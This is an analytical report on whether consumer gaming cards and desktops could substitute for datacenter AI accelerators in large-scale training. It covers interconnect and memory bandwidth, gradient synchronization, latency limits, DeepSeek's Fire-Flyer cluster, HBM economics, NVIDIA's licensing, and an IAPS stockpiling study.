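|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 9.2 MB | 53 | 20 | 184 |
| Pipeline | 0.03 MB | 53 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Expert | 42 MB | 425 | 93 | 839 |

With tensor parallelism over the network card, an H100 would spend more than three-quarters of its time waiting, because the next multiplication usually can't start until the exchange finishes. Expert parallelism over the same card would also spend more time on exchanges than on arithmetic. Both methods therefore need scale-up links. Pipeline traffic is negligible even on the slower network.

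*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that tensor parallelism across eight chips is 10 to 30 times slower in servers that have only PCI Express, and advises against splitting a layer over more than two chips in such servers. That factor is close to the ratio between the link speeds, so it probably describes only the exchange of results, and a whole step would slow down less. An RTX 5090 would lose a smaller share of its speed than an H100 because its arithmetic is slower. It would need 251 millionths of a second to calculate its share of each token and 143 to exchange results, if all eight cards could use their slots at full speed at once.

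### Combining the methods

Large runs usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server and use pipeline and data parallelism between servers. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve throughput even with fast links between servers. For models of 175 and 530 billion parameters, their own combination was 70% faster than ZeRO's stage 3, which sends more data between servers. According to *Optimus-CC* (2023), the data and pipeline exchanges still often limit Megatron's speed because they cross the network.

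Expert parallelism is harder to fit into one server because a large model's experts may need dozens of chips. Manufacturers have responded by using scale-up links to join chips into larger groups. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) reports that these groups have grown from 8 to 72 GPUs, that groups of 1,152 are planned, and that Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 accelerators. In NVIDIA's 72-chip GB300 rack, every GPU has a link to each of 18 switch chips, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). Any two GPUs can therefore exchange data entirely over the rack's fast network.

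*Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) presents training software for these racks. It cites earlier findings that expert layers can take more than half the time of a large training run. The software raised training throughput by 41% on 512 GPUs at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Both the old and the new software ran on Cursor's production system, so the gain doesn't measure the value of the racks.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on one of NVIDIA's models, comes closer to measuring the value of the link. The reinforcement-learning software had assigned work to chips without regard to which rack they were in, so some expert traffic crossed InfiniBand. Keeping that traffic on NVLink raised throughput by 20%, but the run also worked without this change. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes training on servers with only eight B300s per NVLink group, so any larger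 group has to communicate over the cluster network. Each of those chips has a network connection of about 800 Gb/s, far faster than any home network.

### Synchronizing 70 billion gradients

The gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB when stored at 16 bits each. Each node in a data-parallel run receives about twice that, or 280 GB, in every step, according to the all-reduce formula.

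For comparison, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that Apertus, an open 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 4,096 GPUs at about 723 tokens per second each, or about 3 million per second in total. At that rate, a training step on a batch of 4 million tokens, the size used for GPT-3 and Falcon-180B, would take about 1.4 seconds. This includes some communication time, so the computation alone would take a little less.

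| Link | One-way speed | Time for 280 GB | Multiple of a 1.4-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, B200 | 900 GB/s | 0.3 seconds | 0.2 |
| NVLink, H100 | 450 GB/s | 0.6 seconds | 0.4 |
| PCI Express, RTX 5090 | 64 GB/s | 4.4 seconds | 3 |
| One 400 Gb/s network card | 50 GB/s | 5.6 seconds | 4 |
| Home upload at 60 Mb/s (assumed) | 0.0075 GB/s | 10.4 hours | 27,000 |

A datacenter server avoids a wait of four training steps by dividing the traffic among several network cards. With eight chips and eight cards, each card carries 35 GB and finishes in 0.7 seconds. Spreading each copy of the model over 32 chips, with eight-way tensor and four-way pipeline parallelism, reduces the load to less than 9 GB per card and the time to under 0.2 seconds. Software can hide most of that time by sending the gradients of some layers while the chips are still calculating others.

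This doesn't work over a home connection. An RTX 5090 running at 40% of its peak would process about 200 tokens per second if it could hold the model. It would have to process 7.4 million tokens between exchanges to spend as long computing as uploading, so a single home would need more than the whole 4-million-token batch. Training a model of this size at home therefore requires exchanging far less data or exchanging it less often, as low-communication training does.

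Distance itself is a much smaller obstacle. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run across 23 US sites, joined in a ring by 4,800 km of fibre, with a full gradient exchange at every step. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each step takes about 4.8 seconds. Light travels the length of the fibre in 24 milliseconds. With links of 6 million Gb/s, the exchange would take about 220 milliseconds and add at most 5% to the training time. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters. By contrast, a 10 Gb/s business internet connection could synchronize a model of only about 560 million parameters in a second.

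### Why a bigger batch doesn't solve the problem

With a larger batch, each node does more computing between exchanges. But the model is updated fewer times for the same amount of text, so each update has to improve it more to compensate.

The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient that all the training text would give. Adding tokens reduces the noise, but the benefit eventually runs out. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation from McCandlish and colleagues, in which one step with b tokens lowers the loss, the measure of a model's prediction error, by

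ΔL = ΔLmax / (1 + bnoise/b).

Here ΔLmax is the improvement that a noise-free gradient would give, and bnoise measures how noisy the gradients are. When b equals bnoise, a step achieves half the maximum improvement. Doubling the batch from there raises that to two-thirds, so twice the arithmetic gives a third more progress per step. The critical batch size, beyond which these diminishing returns set in, equals bnoise in this approximation.

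A model's critical batch size rises as the model improves, but published estimates disagree about how fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline estimate is that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with a million times the compute could use a batch only ten times as large. Epoch AI also cites a rule from Zhang and colleagues, 17.75 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For 1.4 trillion training tokens, the rule gives a critical batch size of about 9 million tokens. Epoch AI extrapolates from work by Bergsma and colleagues to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for its 23-site scenario, which uses 2,000 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on export-version H800 chips, used a batch of at most 63 million tokens.

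If the batch size stays fixed, adding chips gives each chip less work per exchange. Suppose the 4,096-chip run above has 512 servers, each holding its own copy of the model and processing about 8,000 tokens per step. With four times as many servers, each would process about 2,000 tokens per step in roughly 0.35 seconds, but would still have to receive 280 GB.

*Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) simulated this effect for GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, on up to 8,000 GPUs. With 100 Gb/s between servers, the speedup from adding GPUs was up to 9.7 times smaller than the ideal. The simulation adds the time for the gradient exchange to the time for the rest of the step, so software that overlaps the two would do better. H200 clusters lost less to communication per GPU than H100 clusters, because the H200's larger memory reduces the need to split the model.

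### Latency and the efficiency of real clusters

Latency is the delay before even a tiny message arrives, and more bandwidth doesn't shorten it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it at about one millionth of a second for a single InfiniBand message and 10 millionths for an all-reduce among eight GPUs over NVLink. A typical matrix multiplication in a large run takes 1 to 10 thousandths of a second, so the delay hardly matters if chips exchange a few large messages.

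Latency matters more when chips exchange many messages. Tensor parallelism in an 80-layer model needs 320 all-reduces, one after another, for each microbatch. At 10 microseconds each, the latency adds up to about three milliseconds. Between sites 1,000 km apart, it would add at least 1.6 seconds, even over a link with unlimited bandwidth. Data parallelism incurs the delay only about once per training step, so distance slows it far less.

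Small messages slowed the Apertus run even inside one supercomputer. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* describes a "communication wall" that became the main bottleneck once training was stable. The software was sending many small messages, and the fixed delay on each one added up even where bandwidth was sufficient. After tuning, scaling from 32 to 4,096 GPUs achieved about 80% of the ideal speed-up.

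At 723 tokens per second, each Apertus GPU did about 304 teraFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, or 31% of an H100's peak. In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues reached 52% of peak on 3,072 A100s with a trillion-parameter model. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because developers differ on whether to count recomputed activations, but part of the difference may come from the network. Alps gives each GPU 200 Gb/s, the same as NVIDIA's A100 servers did, even though its GPUs calculate about three times as fast and so need faster links to stay equally busy.

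### How large a run can become

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that combines these limits. For a run of a given size, it searches for the smallest cluster and the best mix of the four methods that would finish in three months. Epoch AI's threshold of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP comes from this simulator and applies to dense models (those without experts) on H100 servers. Above it, utilization, the share of peak arithmetic that goes into training, falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The threshold for mixture-of-experts models was 7 × 10²⁸. For dense models on the older A100, it was slightly higher than on the H100, at 3 × 10²⁸, because arithmetic speed had increased more from the A100 to the H100 than memory bandwidth and link speed had.

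The simulation assumes servers of eight GPUs on a uniform InfiniBand network and 20 training tokens per parameter. The batch size grows with the sixth root of compute, and the number of layers grows with the parameter count to the power 0.27. The simulation also makes the favourable assumptions that no chip fails, every expert receives an equal share of tokens, and the chips never have to recompute activations.

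A run could continue past this threshold at lower efficiency until it reached what Epoch AI calls the latency wall. A model with N parameters trained on 20N tokens in batches of B needs 20N/B steps. Each step has to pass through every layer forward and backward, with two multiplications per layer each way, and each multiplication takes at least the latency t. The run therefore finishes in time only if

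N ≤ (training time × B) / (80 × layers × t).

For a three-month training run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of nine millionths of a second, the limit is a model of about 400 trillion parameters, which would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Adding chips wouldn't raise that limit.

Newer hardware probably raises the efficiency threshold only slightly. In the simulation, joining all the H100s by NVLink, instead of in groups of eight, raised it from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹. NVIDIA's newer racks join only 72 chips, and each chip does more than twice as much arithmetic as an H100, which offsets some of the gain. The racks don't move the latency wall unless they also cut latency. In the simulation, joining all the chips by NVLink and cutting latency tenfold raised the efficiency threshold to 5 × 10³¹.

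Batch size has a larger effect. Epoch AI's threshold rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP under the rule from Zhang and colleagues, and to 3 × 10³³ under an even steeper rule that DeepSeek's researchers fitted to their own models, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that rather optimistic. The 23-site scenario already assumes a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 30% utilization, but it doesn't test the earlier threshold because it depends on the batch of 1.1 billion tokens and Epoch AI assumes that coordination inside each site is solved.

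These limits leave room for much larger training runs on accelerators. When Epoch AI wrote the scenario, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of the original threshold. Cost may limit training before bandwidth does, since a 10³⁰ FLOP run would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### Fire-Flyer: 10,000 chips without full NVLink

DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2 cluster is hard to reconcile with the claim that large clusters need fast links. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024) describes about 10,000 A100s that plug into PCI Express slots, eight to a server. Each server had one 200 Gb/s network card and, at first, no NVLink, whereas NVIDIA's standard A100 server has nine such cards and connects all eight GPUs by NVLink.

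DeepSeek made up for some of the missing hardware with its own software, HFReduce. Each GPU copies its gradients to the server's main memory, where the CPU adds them together. The server then exchanges only the combined result with other servers and returns the total to its GPUs. This roughly halves the traffic through the slots compared with NVIDIA's standard communication library. In tests on up to 1,440 GPUs, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s for NVIDIA's library.

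The cluster cost about half as much as an equivalent built from NVIDIA's servers. It needed 122 network switches instead of 1,320, and each server cost 60% as much and used about 40% less power. An and colleagues put its performance at about 80% of the standard design's. However, that figure comes from a matrix-multiplication benchmark, which measures the chips and hardly tests the links between them. On that benchmark, the PCI Express version of the A100 reached 83% of the standard version's speed.

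Going from 64 to 512 GPUs cut the training step time for LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. An and colleagues report this as 91% efficiency, but the step times give 82%. Each GPU did useful arithmetic at about 51% of its peak with 64 GPUs and 42% with 512, which is respectable for a cluster with so little network bandwidth. A 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model kept 93% efficiency when it went from 40 to 320 GPUs, but only 76% at 640.

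Both models were small and the batches were large. In the 512-GPU test, each GPU processed about 16,000 tokens per step, compared with about 1,000 in the 4,096-GPU example above, and so did much more computing per exchange. The published language-model tests used at most 640 GPUs, so they don't show how well all 10,000 would have worked together on one large model.

Fire-Flyer also provides little evidence about gaming cards, because it omitted only some datacenter hardware. Its A100s still had 40 GB of HBM each, and InfiniBand still connected the servers. The cluster does show that a developer can save a lot of money on NVLink and network cards when a model needs little tensor parallelism.

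DeepSeek added some of the missing links as its models grew. When it turned to large language models, it installed NVLink bridges that joined the GPUs in pairs at 600 GB/s, mainly for tensor parallelism. The bridges were also a weak point, and NVLink errors made up 43% of the GPU errors recorded over a year. For the next design, aimed at mixture-of-experts models, An and colleagues planned one network card per GPU, as in NVIDIA's H100 servers, because data exchanges among experts had become crucial.

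## Why gaming cards, laptops and phones lack these parts

How long the first half of premise 2 holds depends on why consumer devices lack HBM and fast scale-up links now. Gaming cards lack HBM mainly because it is expensive, and they lack NVLink mainly because NVIDIA chose to remove it. Physics is the main obstacle only in phones and thin laptops, which can't shed the heat from very fast memory.

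### How HBM is built

HBM gets its speed from a very large number of fairly slow wires. The manufacturer makes thousands of holes through each memory die in a stack and fills them with metal to form through-silicon vias. Tiny beads of solder called microbumps connect each die to the next, as Macri (2015) explained in slides on AMD's first HBM product. A logic die at the bottom of the stack passes data to and from the processor. The stacks and the processor sit on a silicon base called an interposer, which carries much finer wiring than a circuit board can.

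That product, the Fiji gaming chip, had 4,096 data lines to its memory, each running at 1 gigabit per second, for a total of 512 GB/s. AMD's previous top gaming card, the R9 290X, had 512 lines to its GDDR5 memory, according to AnandTech's *The AMD Radeon R9 Fury X Review*. Each line ran at 5 gigabits per second, for a total of 320 GB/s.

Short, slow wires also save energy. AMD (2015) measured 42.66 GB/s per watt for Fiji's HBM and 10.66 GB/s per watt for the R9 290X's GDDR5, or about 2.9 and 11.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. At those rates, the 8,000 GB/s of a B200 would take 188 watts with HBM and 750 watts with GDDR5. Both kinds of memory have become more efficient since then, so this is only a rough estimate of the saving. The entire B300, which has the same memory bandwidth as the B200, has a power rating of 1,100 watts, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been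 in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

GDDR suits a gaming card like the RTX 5090, which uses 16 GDDR7 chips that each supply 112 GB/s. Matching the B200's 8,000 GB/s would take 72 of these chips around one processor, which would be impractical for lack of room.

LPDDR comes closer to HBM in energy per bit. In 2025, Samsung described a stacked memory for phones, often called mobile HBM, with a target of 1.9 picojoules per bit. Samsung said this was 54% less than LPDDR5X, the type in current phones, which implies that LPDDR5X uses about 4 picojoules per bit. LPDDR is slow mainly because devices connect to it over few data lines.

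A phone can dissipate only about 5 watts of heat continuously. Even at 1.9 picojoules per bit, matching the RTX 5090's 1,792 GB/s would take 27 watts for the memory alone. Samsung's target of just over 200 GB/s would take about 3 watts at full speed. Samsung expected the first phones with this memory in 2028. They would have about three times the bandwidth of a current flagship phone, but less than DGX Spark.

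### What HBM costs

HBM makers don't publish their prices, but one large sale gives a rough idea. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 for about $1.4 billion, or $200 per stack. If each stack held 16 GB, the usual size in the older HBM2E generation, the price was $12.50 per gigabyte. GDDR6, the memory in most gaming cards at the time, had sold for roughly $3 per gigabyte on the open market in 2023. The newer HBM3E costs more, and prices for all kinds of memory have risen since.

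By these figures, replacing 32 GB of GDDR with HBM would have added about $300 to the cost of a gaming card's parts, before packaging. Some buyers of a $2,000 card would have paid that. The stronger reason to leave HBM out is that the same stacks bring in more revenue in an accelerator. Two current stacks would give a gaming card about the same bandwidth as the RTX 5090. An accelerator uses eight stacks and, by IAPS's comparison, sells for more than ten times as much as a high-end gaming card, so it brings in at least 2.5 times as much revenue for every two stacks.

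HBM also needs advanced packaging, which GDDR and LPDDR don't need. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mounts processors and HBM on an interposer in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). In late 2024 and early 2025, NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI. TSMC has since expanded that capacity, but the four companies still used about 80–85% of it by the end of 2025.

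By then, memory had become scarcer than packaging. The same four companies bought nearly all the HBM made in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the four companies' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. According to The Business Times' *Memory shortage to hit Nvidia China approvals, US lawmaker says*, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that his company was the only buyer of HBM4, the newest generation.

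### HBM in gaming cards

AMD put HBM in gaming cards before any company put it in an accelerator. Black (2016) recounts in *The Road to the AMD "Fiji" GPU* that AMD went through more than 15 prototypes over eight and a half years to reach Fiji, the GPU in those cards. The top Fiji card, the Fury X, launched at $649, compared with $549 for the R9 290X two years earlier. It had 60% more memory bandwidth than the older card, and its processor and memory together took up much less of the circuit board.

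However, Fiji's four stacks held only 1 GB each, so the Fury X had no more memory than the R9 290X. Early HBM also had low capacity in datacenters. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA's first accelerator with HBM, in 2016, had more than twice the bandwidth of a GDDR model from the same year but half the memory, at 16 GB.

AMD used HBM in some gaming cards until 2019. Its Radeon VII, which sold for $699, had 16 GB of HBM and 1,024 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Three years later, NVIDIA's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, had slightly less bandwidth, at 1,008 GB/s.

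AMD's next gaming cards went back to GDDR, probably because it had become good enough. The speed of each GDDR line rose from 5 gigabits per second on the R9 290X to 28 on the RTX 5090, so 512 lines now carry 5.6 times as much data. Games also reuse much of their data soon after first using it, so a large on-chip cache reduces traffic to memory. AMD added 128 MB of cache to its top gaming chip in 2020, and NVIDIA greatly enlarged its caches in 2022. Meanwhile, AI companies began to pay far more for HBM than gamers would.

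### NVLink and the driver licence

NVIDIA's gaming cards used to have NVLink. The RTX 3090 of 2020 could exchange data with a second card over it at about 112 GB/s in both directions combined, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100 accelerator.

NVIDIA removed the NVLink connector from the RTX 40 series in 2022. Huang told reporters that engineers wanted the chip area for AI processing and that PCI Express 5 was fast enough to replace NVLink, according to TechPowerUp's *Jensen Confirms* (2022). NVIDIA then corrected him, because the new cards had only PCI Express 4, which carries about 64 GB/s. The company said this was plenty for graphics. The RTX 5090 later added PCI Express 5, which has slightly more bandwidth than the RTX 3090's NVLink.

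Huang's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Link circuits take up space on a chip, and few games still supported two cards. But NVIDIA also dropped NVLink from the expensive workstation card of the same generation, which users complained about in *RTX A6000 ADA*, a thread on its developer forum. The removal therefore gave AI buyers a reason to choose an accelerator, but not a workstation card, over a gaming card.

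Some limits are imposed by the driver and don't save any chip area. Two cards can exchange data directly through their PCI Express slots, but NVIDIA's driver blocks this on the RTX 4090, so data has to pass through the computer's main memory. In 2024, the small company tiny corp published a modified driver that allowed direct transfers between RTX 4090s, which shows that the hardware already supported them.

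NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card uses the same chip design as the RTX 5090 but has three times as much memory, 96 GB of GDDR7. It also does 16-bit calculations at full speed when it keeps running totals at 32 bits, while the RTX 5090 does them at half speed. NVIDIA sells a server version as well, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Powers the AI Future* describes servers that connect these cards through NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network chips. According to IAPS, Chinese workshops have fitted gaming cards with larger memory chips.

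NVIDIA's driver licence is the clearest evidence of market segmentation, in which a company keeps similar products apart so that it can charge some buyers more. *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* (Morris, 2018) reported that NVIDIA had changed the licence to forbid using its gaming cards in datacenters, except for blockchain work such as cryptocurrency mining. NVIDIA told The Register (2018) that it had not designed the cards for the heat and round-the-clock operation of a datacenter. But miners also run large numbers of cards at full load day and night, so this doesn't explain the exception for them. Protecting accelerator sales would explain it, because miners had little reason to buy accelerators.

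NVIDIA also said it didn't mean to stop researchers who use gaming cards on a smaller scale, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*. The February 2025 version of NVIDIA's licence no longer includes the blockchain exception. It states that software for gaming cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment" but doesn't define a datacenter. Because the licence is a contract, it is probably a stronger deterrent for a cloud company that depends on NVIDIA than for a buyer beyond the reach of US courts.

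NVIDIA could remove the datacenter clause or allow direct transfers without changing any hardware. Bringing back NVLink would require a new chip design, so that barrier would take longer to remove.

### Whether the gap is widening

The gap between accelerators and gaming cards has widened since 2020, although older data show no such trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared 47 AI accelerators from 2010–2023 with 1,948 other GPUs from 2006–2021. In both groups, 32-bit throughput doubled every 2.3 years. Memory bandwidth doubled about every 4 years for accelerators and every 3.6 years for the other GPUs. Memory capacity doubled about every 4 years for accelerators and every 3 years for the others. Memory seemed to improve faster in the other GPUs, but the uncertainty ranges for accelerators were 3 to 5 years for bandwidth and 3 to 6 years for capacity, so the difference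 may not be real.

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Their 16-bit throughput grew by 62% a year, and their memory bandwidth by 23%. Among models with HBM, which NVIDIA introduced in 2016, bandwidth grew by 27% a year, about 14 percentage points faster than among models with GDDR, which implies roughly 13% for GDDR. The GDDR figure is only a loose guide to gaming cards, because the GDDR models in the study are datacenter products, some of them small and low-power.

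The table compares NVIDIA's top accelerators with its top gaming cards, giving each accelerator figure as a multiple of the gaming card's. The A100 is the 80 GB version, with 312 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and 2,039 GB/s of memory bandwidth. For links, the table compares the accelerator's NVLink with the gaming card's fastest connection, which was also NVLink in 2020 and is now PCI Express.

| Quantity | A100 ÷ RTX 3090 (2020) | B200 ÷ RTX 5090 (2024–25) | Rubin ÷ RTX 5090 (2026) |
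|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 4.4 | 11 | 19 |
| Memory capacity | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.2 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Fastest link | 5.3 | 14 | 23 |

The accelerator's lead in memory bandwidth grew the most, nearly fivefold in six years, while its lead in capacity grew less than threefold. The last column somewhat overstates the trend because Rubin is newer than the RTX 5090.

Up to the B200, the gap between datacenter and gaming cards widened largely because of packaging, since a B200 contains two large processor dies and the RTX 5090 has one. Each B200 die has 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 2.2 times the RTX 5090's, which is the same lead as in 2020. The per-die lead in arithmetic grew only from 4.4 times to 5.4 times. Rubin also has two dies, but its HBM4 memory gives each die 5.4 times the RTX 5090's bandwidth.

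Accelerators have also improved faster because their buyers will pay more. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices of datacenter GPUs rose about 15% a year, while memory bandwidth per dollar improved only 8% a year. A gaming-card maker can't raise prices that quickly without losing most of its customers.

Arithmetic throughput in accelerators has long grown faster than memory bandwidth and link speed. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) puts the growth over 20 years at 60,000 times for peak arithmetic, 100 times for memory bandwidth and 30 times for interconnect bandwidth, or about 73%, 26% and 19% a year. Part of the growth in arithmetic comes from using numbers with fewer bits. From the A100 to the B200, 16-bit throughput rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

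The newest accelerators have partly reversed this pattern. From the B200 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 2.4 times and 16-bit arithmetic 1.8 times. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, a measure that also accounts for memory and links between chips, had grown 4.6 times.

NVLink has improved much faster than PCI Express, the general-purpose slot that gaming cards use. According to Epoch AI, PCI Express went from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023, or about 12% a year. NVLink went from 900 GB/s on the H100 to 3,000 GB/s on Rubin in four years, or about 35% a year.

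### Desktop computers with fast links

Fast network ports have begun to appear on desktop computers, contrary to premise 2. DGX Spark has a 200 Gb/s network connection, which carries 25 GB/s each way, half of what an H100 gets from a 400 Gb/s network card. NVIDIA advertises that two linked DGX Sparks can run a model with up to 405 billion parameters.

DGX Spark has a lot of network bandwidth relative to its computing speed. If its 16-bit rate is an eighth of its 4-bit rate, as on the RTX 5090, it does about 62 teraFLOP/s and has eight times as much network bandwidth per teraFLOP/s as an H100. It would take 11 seconds to receive 280 GB, the gradient traffic for one step of a 70-billion-parameter model. If it could hold the model, it would process about 660 tokens in that time at 40% of its peak speed, compared with 7.4 million for an RTX 5090 during the same exchange over a home connection.

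Price is the larger obstacle. Matching the 16-bit arithmetic throughput of one H100 would take 16 DGX Sparks, which would cost about $64,000 at the launch price of $3,999 each. That is roughly twice the commonly quoted price of an H100. So although a fast port can fit into a small computer, it doesn't by itself make the computer a cheap replacement for an accelerator.

Apple's Mac Studio offers more memory and a slower link. The M3 Ultra version launched in 2025 with up to 512 GB of memory at 819 GB/s, so two of them could just hold a 1.7-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. They can connect over a Thunderbolt 5 cable at 80 Gb/s (10 GB/s) each way. In late 2025, Apple added software that lets linked Macs read one another's memory directly, which reduces latency.

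Linked Macs suit inference better than training. Exchanging the 280 GB of gradients would take 28 seconds over one Thunderbolt cable, compared with 0.6 seconds over an H100's NVLink. The M3 Ultra model has six Thunderbolt ports, so at most seven machines can all be cabled directly to one another. A larger cluster would have to pass data through intermediate machines or use a slower Ethernet network.

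### Accelerators without HBM

Some datacenter chips work without HBM. NVIDIA has long sold datacenter GPUs with GDDR, such as the T4 and the L40, based on its designs for gaming and workstation cards. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Axera's AX8860P, an inference chip that uses LPDDR5X, and reports that PieceMakers is trying to bond memory directly onto the processor. It also reports that training accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend series, still need HBM.

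Other companies keep the model in SRAM, very fast memory built into the processor. Groq's inference chip has hundreds of megabytes of SRAM and about 80,000 GB/s of bandwidth, ten times that of a B200, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. SRAM takes up a lot of chip area, so each chip holds very little. Groq's first-generation chip holds 230 MB, so a 30-billion-parameter model stored in 16.2 GB would need 71 of them.

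Large-scale training doesn't strictly require HBM. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with tens of gigabytes of SRAM, and its systems have trained language models with billions of parameters by streaming the weights from separate, ordinary memory. But this approach still depends on very high memory bandwidth, and a wafer-sized processor is even less likely than HBM to end up in a home computer.

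### The memory shortage of 2026

Demand for HBM also raises the price of memory in consumer devices, because manufacturers make HBM, GDDR, LPDDR and ordinary computer memory on similar production lines. Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM3E uses about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of DDR5, the current memory for ordinary computers. A factory that switches to HBM therefore makes fewer gigabytes.

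Memory costs rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, largely because of this switch, according to AI Frontiers. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of older DDR4 memory rose by as much as another 50% in the first quarter of 2026 as large suppliers moved production to server memory and HBM. The shortage continued into late 2026. SK Hynix said after the third quarter that some customers were accepting shorter HBM stacks so that the same output of memory would yield more stacks.

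For now, the shortage supports premise 2. Makers of phones, laptops and gaming cards pay more for the memory they already use, which makes it harder to add capacity without raising retail prices. A gaming card with 64 GB would need twice as much memory as the RTX 5090, from suppliers that can earn more by selling to AI companies.

New factories could ease the shortage. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned sites could raise its monthly total above 600,000. Tom's Hardware expects its new Shanghai factory to reach volume production in 2027. CXMT makes LPDDR and DDR5 but lists no GDDR among its products, so the extra supply would probably help phones and laptops before gaming cards.

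A fall in AI spending would affect gaming cards more directly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would be able to make more HBM than datacenter customers wanted, and TSMC would have spare packaging capacity. If HBM and packaging became cheap enough, AMD or NVIDIA could find it worthwhile to put HBM in a gaming card again, although developing one would probably take several years.

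## What large numbers of gaming cards could train

A buyer who can't get accelerators could try to make up for the weaknesses of gaming cards by using more of them. Premise 2 implies that this would fail, and for the largest training runs it probably would. But an organization with a few thousand gaming cards in its own buildings could train useful smaller models, possibly for less than accelerators would cost.

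### The IAPS stockpiling study

IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, simulated how many high-end gaming cards Chinese buyers could gather by 2035. The study probably dates from 2024, because it asks Congress to approve a budget request for fiscal year 2025. To estimate how much slower gaming cards would be in training, IAPS reviewed published research and interviewed experts in distributed computing. It considered three scenarios:

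- In the baseline scenario, the buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chip-making largely succeeded and policy on gaming cards didn't change much.
- In the massive investment scenario, the buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS found this implausible, because imports on that scale would probably bring countermeasures, and treated it as an upper limit.
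- In the improved enforcement scenario, the buyers have less access to the legal market and also have to rely on illicit trade.

IAPS found that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut the total to about a third. Such a stockpile could quickly repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Within five years, it could train a model with as much computation as IAPS then expected GPT-5 to use. It would still fall short of the frontier and would probably provide at most a fifth of the computing power that IAPS expected from Chinese-made AI chips.

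These results already account for gaming cards being slower than accelerators, which IAPS estimated as a factor of three in 2025 and five in 2035. If a gaming card costs a tenth as much as an accelerator, it still does about 3.3 times as much training per dollar spent on chips in 2025 and twice as much in 2035.

### How the forecasts have held up

Accelerators have pulled ahead of gaming cards faster than IAPS expected. It expected them to go from three times as fast as gaming cards to five times as fast in a decade, a relative gain of about 5% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit throughput in NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090 it doubled about every 2.8 years. The B200, which Epoch AI says made up most of NVIDIA's AI chip sales by mid-2025, has 11 times the RTX 5090's 16-bit throughput.

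Even the 2025 estimate looks low. IAPS named memory bandwidth as a main cause of the penalty, and the H100 has 3.3 times as much as the RTX 4090, the top gaming card at the time. But pretraining depends more on arithmetic, which the H100 does six times as fast.

The models IAPS used as yardsticks have also become less useful. Open models that fit on a single gaming card now outperform GPT-4, so few buyers would want to repeat its training. According to OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, GPT-5 used less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A stockpile could therefore probably match GPT-5's actual training run sooner than IAPS expected.

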